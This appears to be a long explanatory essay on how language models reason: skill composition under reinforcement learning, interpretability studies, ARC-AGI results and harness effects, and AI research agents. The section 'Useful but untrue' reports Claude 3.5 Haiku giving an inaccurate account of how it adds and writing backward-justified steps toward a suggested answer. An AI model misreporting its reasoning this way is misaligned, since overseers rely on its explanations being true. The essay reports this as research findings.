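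Most results are positive when models practice combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Training on chains of two problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle problems with more numbers than those in training, and expressions whose shapes were not in the training data. The models learned balanced expressions like (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) first, and stayed unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 20 − (3 × (4 − 2)).

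Sun and colleagues found it in programming too. They trained their model to write simulations of a ball bouncing in a container. Some training problems had a moving container and others had gravity, for example, but none had both. On several such combinations, the trained model solved 60 to 70% of the problems, compared with almost none before training. It still failed almost completely when the starting conditions made the ball repeat its path exactly. Sun and colleagues think such cases call for a new kind of insight, though an accurate simulation should handle a repeating path such as a ball bouncing straight up and down.

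The real disagreement is about whether a model must have seen combinations before reinforcement learning starts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained their clock-arithmetic model on chains of three to five problems. This worked if its worked examples had included chains of two, and it had no effect at all if they hadn't. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further. In their experiments with models of up to 32 billion weights, the ability to combine steps came from a handful of worked examples that couldn't be solved by a shortcut, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it. (The models trained on letter shifts, which could ignore the second instruction and still be right, had examples of the opposite kind.)

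The length of the chains used at the start of training may explain part of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already solve some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three or more, and a model that has never linked two problems may solve so few of these that there is nothing to reinforce. Nobody seems to have tested this by adding pairs to that training. A theoretical result is consistent with this explanation. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Foster and others proved that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

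### Small models and short training

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Training in *Select and Improve* used 1,024 problems and took two to three hours per run on at most four graphics processors. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would make a model outperform its base model at every k. Making 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of eight, had improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

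The companies with the strongest models don't seem to have published comparable tests. Outsiders can't run them without the base models, which these companies rarely release. So we don't know whether the curves cross for a leading model of 2026, or at what k.

The term "base model" is also becoming less clear. Web text now contains many of reasoning models' chains of thought, and developers may add more to the training data on purpose. A base model that has learned from them will do better at large k, so its own reinforcement learning will appear to add less, even though reinforcement learning of an earlier model produced those chains.

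### Which templates survive training?

These experiments weaken the stored-answers version of the template claim more than the other two versions. The functions and tapes were artificial, and the models solved test problems that were not among the training problems. Stored answers also could not have helped with func_16, because it had no meaning outside the experiment.

The idea that a model has a fixed set of stored procedures fits part of the evidence well. We would then expect training to shift the model towards the procedures that work without adding new ones, as happened with the forward-only and backward-only models. But a model that could only apply whole procedures would not have improved on combinations of three functions by practising pairs, and certainly not on Countdown.

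The view that models combine learned steps, though not freely, accounts for more of the results. Models that knew two functions still had to practise combining functions before they could apply one after the other, and even then accuracy fell quickly as the number of functions grew. If a model's only mistakes were in applying individual functions, getting 64% of two-function problems right would mean a mistake in about one application in five. At that rate it should get 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems right, but the actual figures were about 30% and 15%.

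Ruthenis was right that reinforcement learning faces an obstacle on very hard problems, where a model almost never produces a correct attempt. Partial credit and well-chosen easier problems helped a model overcome this obstacle in one family of puzzles but not in another. In both families, people had supplied the intermediate goals.

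## What happens inside a model while it solves a problem?

A program that adds by carrying and a program that adds by applying hundreds of narrow rules can get the same score on a test. To find out which kind of method a language model uses, researchers examine its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. With an open model they can record all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

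### Reading, changing and tracing

One method is to train a small separate program, called a probe, to read information from the model's activations. After a model has processed "The spy helped the poet.", a probe might learn to tell who helped whom from the activations at the full stop. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. But the model may never use it, and a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself.

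To test whether a model uses the information held in an activation, researchers can change the activation and observe the output. If the answer changes as predicted, the activation helped to cause it. However, an altered activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and almost any disturbance has some effect, so these experiments need controls, such as random changes of the same size. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because if two parts of a model do the same job, disabling one may make no difference.

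Tracing combines many such measurements into a diagram of which components passed information to which others as the model produced an answer. Each diagram describes one input and leaves out weak contributions. For large models, the diagram usually describes a simplified copy of the network, so researchers have to check its predictions on the original.

### Searching a network of facts

Suppose that if Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded and has fur. If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver, and if she has fur, she sheds. Given that Alice is a mammal, one should start a proof that she can shiver by concluding that she is warm-blooded, because having fur does not help prove that she can shiver. Choosing the right first step requires looking ahead.

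Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to choose the first step toward a goal in networks of up to 41 numbered points, without writing anything else. They trained one model on ordinary random networks, where the goal is usually one or two steps away. It chose correctly 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% of the time at five. They trained another on networks where all distances were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work, and it was almost perfect at every distance up to 20, the longest that fit in its input.

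To see how the second model did this, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time, working back from the last layer to the first, and noted which changes weakened the answer. They then altered the input to learn what information each important operation used. They found that the model searches from every point at once. For each point, it stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The sets can double in size with each layer, much like the pieces of chain in the lookup experiments by Tian and colleagues.

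At each distance, the researchers found an unbroken series of merges in 92 to 99% of the problems they examined, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. This is good evidence that training can produce a general search procedure. But the same method found one in 97% of the five-step problems for the first model, which got most of those problems wrong. The tracing showed that the relevant information had reached the end of the network, but not that the model chose correctly from it.

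The procedure became harder to learn as the networks of points grew. Almost no training run of an eight-layer model succeeded on networks of up to 50 points, and models with 60 million weights learned no more reliably than models with about a million. When the models could write out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backtracks, they needed only three layers, but they still struggled with larger networks. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't give them robust search abilities under standard training. However, they did not test models near commercial size, and they suggest that starting with easy problems might help.

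### Texas and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations in one of the company's own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a two-hop question like the ones about John Lennon's spouse, the model represented "Texas" internally before answering "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which a stored link from Dallas straight to Austin would not explain.

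The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. Given a line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line before writing that line's first word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So although a language model produces one token at a time, it can choose an early word to suit a later one.

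These examples show that the model can use intermediate steps. We can't infer from them how often it does, because the researchers chose the examples and say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using two parallel paths, rather than the method children learn at school. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

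This method is reliable if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, 95, since the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a model can store them all. But two such paths aren't enough for ten-digit numbers, because a rough size and a last digit don't determine the digits in the middle. A model that added only this way would need more rules, or would have to write out the addition column by column.

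Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in several open models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They traced arithmetic to a small share of the models' neurons, the individual units in each layer. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule, such as responding when the result falls in a certain range or when one of the numbers leaves a certain remainder after division by a fixed number. Each neuron makes some answers more probable, and the correct answer becomes the most probable because many rules raise its probability at once. Disabling the neurons behind a rule mainly reduced accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied. They call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

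Because the rules in such a bag overlap, they can produce the right answer to a sum that never occurred in training, which a list of memorized sums could not do. But they don't form a step-by-step procedure that works for numbers of any length. This is close to what one would expect when a network that has to answer in one pass is trained to predict the next token on mostly short sums.

### Who did what to whom

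In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) relayed a Yale University report on work by the linguist Tom McCoy. McCoy compared language models' grasp of symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose pattern appears only when one steps back from the dots. The research appears to be *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026).

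Their question was how lists of numbers can represent structure. If a model represented a sentence by adding up the lists for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. One solution is to combine each word with its role before adding. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1). Multiplying every number for a word by every number for its role gives a small table. With these roles, the subject fills the first column of the table and the object fills the second. "Cats chase dogs" then gives the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3), and "dogs chase cats" gives them in the opposite order. (The verb works the same way and is left out here.)

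The general formula is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the list for the i-th word or symbol, rᵢ is the list for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the pattern is usually invisible to someone looking at the raw numbers.

The researchers fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it did arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks. They then replaced the model's representation of each problem, in every layer, with the formula's output and let the model answer. On all six tasks, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. Formulas that gave every word the same role did worse.

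They could also edit a single part of the structure. With the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. The model usually continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". With the input −2 + 3 × −4, editing the 3 to an 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as predicted 90.3% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because GPT-OSS had to use the altered representation.

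The researchers also fitted the formula with certain pairs of word and role left out. On every task except arithmetic, it still predicted the activations for those pairs far better than it could have if the model stored each pair as a separate item.

The study by McCoy and colleagues examines how a model represents a problem but leaves open how the model solves it. A model could represent 36 + 59 in this orderly way and then add the numbers with a bag of heuristics. The researchers also point out that neural networks often handle known words badly in new positions, even though the representations they found are systematic. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may make mistakes when the word appears as an object. They suggest that a network may form orderly representations only for combinations like those it met in training. Their test can't rule this out, because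 they withheld combinations from the formula but not from the model's training data.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) describes a procedure for continuing a pattern such as "cup, tree, cup; sun, pen", where the next word should be "sun". According to the paper's analysis, attention in early layers turns the words into abstract variables, so that both examples begin with a first item and then a second. Attention in the middle layers uses the pattern of variables to predict that the first item comes next. Later layers look up the word that belongs to that variable. These steps don't depend on what the words mean, so the same procedure could complete a pattern of words the model had never seen together.

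### What "attack" comes to mean

The disguised Blocksworld puzzles, where "pick up" might become "attack", are a good place to look for a similar process in a reasoning model, because the prompt gives the word a meaning that conflicts with its usual one. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on 300 four-block puzzles in 15 disguises.

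QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles in ordinary words and about a third of the disguised ones, where its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the disguise. It did worst when the new words were related to one another, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better when they were unrelated. When the words were random strings, QwQ recognized Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens, so the researchers left that disguise out of most of their analysis. With the other disguises, successful solutions usually took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

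The researchers recorded the activations at each action word every 200 tokens along the chain of thought. At first, the representation of the word for picking up a block differed quite a lot from one disguise to another. As the chain went on, the representations of the same action in different disguises became more alike, and those of different actions moved apart. This levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, about when the model typically stopped examining single actions and began trying out sequences.

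To test whether the change helps, the researchers took representations from late in successful attempts and mixed them into the early part of new attempts, using two parts original to one part inserted. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points. Representations averaged over all the disguises helped more than those from the same disguise, which suggests that the benefit comes from the action's role in the puzzle rather than the particular word.

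The controls complicate this result, because mixing in random numbers also raised accuracy in the first ten or so layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the noise weakened the misleading everyday meanings, which would fit the poor results with "plant" and "harvest". The refined representations clearly outperformed noise only from about layer 20 onwards. Removing them lowered accuracy by just 2.9 percentage points more than a control did. The model even kept reasonable accuracy when all the action words had the same representation for part of the chain. So the refined representations help, but QwQ can evidently get much of the information it needs elsewhere, perhaps by attending back to the rules in the prompt.

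Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created this ability. When QwQ's base model was given QwQ's chains of thought, its representations changed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. The base model could adapt to the new meanings, but on its own it did not write the long chains of thought in which this happens.

### Do the written steps do the work?

In the QwQ experiments, the chain of thought changed how the model represented the puzzle, whether or not each sentence in it was correct. After the maze experiments described earlier, Kambhampati's group tested more directly how much correctness matters by training models on search records unrelated to the maze in question, such as records from a different maze. Quanta Magazine reports that replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't make the models' solutions worse.

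If the models had learned to solve mazes by carrying out the written search, this training should have made them fail. They must have found the path another way, perhaps mostly inside their layers, as the small transformers of Saparov and colleagues did. The result shows that models can give useful answers on this task without writing meaningful steps, but that isn't true of every task. For example, the small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* couldn't track shuffled objects without their chains.

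Researchers have also deleted steps from existing reasoning models' chains of thought. In a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine, 30 to 60% of the steps in open models' chains had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered performance.

The other steps could still be essential. The test may also miss steps that matter, since if a model checks a sum twice, removing either one alone can leave the answer unchanged. A student's rough work probably also contains false starts and repeated checks that one could cross out afterwards. The study does show that a step can appear in the chain without being needed for the answer.

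Kambhampati compares the chains to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the text makes the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, and it hardly matters whether the words make sense. This explains the maze results well but is less convincing for long calculations, where the next step depends on a particular number the model wrote earlier. Changing that number should change the answer, but if the text only jogged the model's memory, any other text with the same effect could replace it.

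### Useful but untrue

A chain of thought is useful if its text helps later passes reach the answer, and truthful if it describes how the model reached the answer. It can have either property without the other.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave an untrue account of how it adds. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. That method correctly gives 95, and the training text is full of explanations of it, but the components the researchers traced didn't use it. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of example, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

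In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation it couldn't do and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote an intermediate result that would lead to it. Its written steps make the suggested answer look like the result of a calculation that didn't produce it. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared this backward approach with the rhymes, where the model also settles on the ending first and then finds a way to get there.

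When a model doing arithmetic writes "carry 1" and reads it back in the next column, it depends on those words, so that part of its chain of thought is both useful and true. But the words don't show how the model found each digit, which may have involved dozens of narrow rules. Even an accurate chain of thought usually describes the results of many forward passes and leaves out what happened within each one.

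Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers does little to change this. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages models to describe their workings faithfully.

Most of these findings come from small or open models. Researchers who spoke to Quanta acknowledged that these models' failures may not occur in the leading ones, whose workings are trade secrets. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders can't repeat the deletion tests on those models.

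### When a procedure and a shortcut disagree

The same model can contain general procedures and narrow shortcuts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, it looks up the last digit in what amounts to a table, but when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identifies Texas first and then Austin. Saparov and colleagues detected their search procedure on nearly all the problems they examined, but they don't rule out that the model also used shortcuts on some of them.

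A transformer can combine methods because each layer adds its results to the list of numbers at a position instead of replacing it. The final list determines a score for every possible next token, so several methods can contribute to one answer. In the problem about the small kiwis, a model may have learned a procedure that favours 190 and an association between mentioning five items and subtracting five, which favours 185. If, to use invented scores, the procedure adds 3 points to 190 and the association adds 4 to 185, the model answers 185. No one seems to have traced this mistake inside a model, but the paths in Claude's addition combine in this way.

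On most familiar problems, the procedure and the shortcut give the same answer, so test scores can't show which one a model used. Altering a problem can make their answers differ, as the disguises did for QwQ. Its accuracy improved when noise disturbed the early layers, as one would expect if everyday associations had been interfering with a procedure the model already partly had.

A model's training data largely determines which methods it learns and how strong they are. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied this using the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve it exactly if no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart, which is 27 steps for three layers. Training problems within this limit push the model towards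 the exact procedure, while problems beyond it push the model towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has. The shortcut is often right because points with many links are more likely to be connected to any given point.

The number of layers indirectly influences what a model learns. When a problem needs more steps than the layers can carry out, training can't reinforce the exact procedure, but it can still reinforce a shortcut that is right more often than not. Ye and colleagues found that both standard and simplified transformers learned the exact procedure instead of a shortcut when the training data left out the hardest problems, those beyond the models' capacity.

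## Can models work out rules they have never met?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at any fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from millions of practice games.

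François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

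A model gains skill from storing many templates. To test whether it can also learn, Chollet needed problems whose rules nobody could have stored in advance.

### A new rule for every task

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published with the paper, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solution to one doesn't solve another. Solving the puzzles takes only very basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical.

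Here is a made-up puzzle of this kind. In the first pair, a blue shape of three cells and a red one of five both end up red. That would fit a rule that everything turns red, but in the second pair, a red shape of two cells, a yellow one of four and a green one of six all end up green. The rule must be that every shape takes the colour of the largest, so if the new grid has a grey shape of three cells and an orange one of seven, both should end up orange.

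According to a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores on these puzzles stayed below 20% for five years, then rose sharply in 2024. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, was released in March 2025. It still uses grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, and people spend about five minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.0% on it in May 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026, respectively.

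### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object she controls or how to win.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer can press a key, see which object moves, and find out which cells block it. When the level ends, she can guess what she just did to meet the goal and test that guess in the next level. The designers make the first level of each game easy, then add complications that players must combine with what they learned earlier.

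ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, played the game tu93 while able to write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze. It then wrote programs for the combat rules and the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

ARC Prize scores models by how many actions they need. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, it scores (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes one-fifteenth of the total score and the last contributes a third.

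At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize had first reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but revised the results in April. A model could score 0.50% by finishing only the first level in about one game out of 13, if it played as efficiently as a person. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

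ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% is not a typical person's score. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Two scores on the same day

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games in September. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what record of the game the model can read.

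OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's harness two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it wrote with them, but the harness deleted its private reasoning after every action. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 42 frames at most, but a game can have hundreds of frames.

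OpenAI then tried a harness that kept the private reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it. With this harness, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

These settings matter a lot because a model's weights stay fixed while it plays. If the harness deletes the passage where the model worked out how patrols move, the model has to work it out again.

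In September ARC Prize therefore tested Astra with two harnesses, each at six settings of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. Astra's notes were terse. In s5i5, a game about changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it listed which cell to click for each operation. The Provider Adapter harness adds features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

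| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well with reasoning effort set to "none" as at the higher settings. Astra should have little hidden reasoning to preserve at "none", so the better record of the game may explain much of the improvement, but ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

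The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, and it shows how far a model gets with only its own notes. The Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the memory features available to its customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning retained, but that was on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played, so Astra's lead is large there too.

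A harness can also contain the solution, or much of it. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on a further game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's response to OpenAI's results. He rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings available to every customer, if the results state the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter meets that condition, so the 99.9% is a genuine result for Astra with a good memory.

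OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% score as reaching the test's ceiling. OpenAI also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck.

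ARC Prize calls this a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also says it was wrong to expect models to need many more actions than people even when they won. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

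Lunt, who doubts that language models think deeply, had expected AI to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027. Astra did a limited version of this more than a year before that deadline.

### Have models learned the format?

A model that has never seen a particular puzzle may still have practised on thousands like it. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two sets of grid puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat this millions of times. Eventually the invented puzzles cover so much of the possible range that a private test puzzle is no longer very new.

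As evidence, ARC Prize quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a puzzle in which the prompt represented colours only as numbers. The model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. Gemini's training data clearly included ARC material. But the original puzzles have been public since 2019, so the quote doesn't show that Google trained Gemini on millions of imitations, or how much any such training helped.

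Systems openly specialized for these puzzles give better evidence that practice helps. NVIDIA's winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition used a model with only 4 billion weights, trained partly on synthetic puzzles, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey reports that a network with 7 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a typical large language model, reached 45% on the original puzzles, and nobody would call that network generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that such tests may measure only skill at one kind of puzzle.

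ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this kind of preparation harder. It published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones different and more difficult. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

These precautions protect the individual games better than the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The article also cites results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar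 way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, though his tests can't identify what data Anthropic used.

Astra may have had similar practice, but it finished nearly all of the 55 private games in the test. Stored answers can't explain that, and a separate stored procedure for each game is almost as unlikely. Astra would have had to combine general steps, such as testing a key, recording what changed and planning a route, to suit each new set of rules. That is transfer, although it may be limited to games like these. A small risk of leaks remains, because ARC Prize has to send the games to the company's servers to test its models.

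Astra also couldn't have reached its score by brute force within a game, because every exploratory move counts as an action. ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline, and finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%. But reasoning between moves doesn't count, so a model can consider any number of possibilities before each move. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

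The score also leaves out part of Chollet's own definition of intelligence. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs once the game has started, but his 2019 definition also accounts for earlier knowledge and practice. If Astra played a million similar games in training, it is less intelligent by that definition than someone who does equally well after a few dozen. Outsiders don't know how many it played. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games, but not on that scale.

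Chollet no longer argues that language models only retrieve patterns. In the April paper, he and his colleagues at ARC Prize say that base models are limited to this but that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence. They say reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and a program can check answers exactly. They say human reasoning, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. That claim is too strong, as people's trouble with Wason's card puzzle shows, but people do often manage in fields where nobody can reliably tell them whether each attempt is right.

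### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on work of that kind. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, so the answers couldn't be in the training data or on the web. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

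For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and access to GPUs and the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, though people fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poor, the writing hard to follow and the contribution small.

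The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had first tried, but they misjudged what their experiments showed. They tested their ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on tables had rejected six approaches after 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

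Rejecting ideas quickly is often sensible in an ARC game. The rules are fixed and the player sees the result of a move immediately, so one clear failure can refute a guess about what a key does. But a failed experiment on a small dataset may only mean that the experiment was too weak to detect the effect.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Other AI models reviewed their drafts, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. One of its reviews contained nearly the same objection as Nguyen's, that failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing would work. But the agents answered such objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than designing a better experiment or starting again. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the reviews mixed serious problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both runs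 ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a conclusion in their papers. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. The agents had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose as a possible bias. They released the reviews and many of the records so others can check their judgement.

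To see whether the harness had caused the faults, the researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Sol found a more realistic dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in about two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had much the same faults. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and Astra came out after the study.

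## Have language models solved problems nobody had solved?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on Twitter that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed.

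Someone who thinks models only have stored answers would expect this, but the work was still useful. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, considered such literature searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

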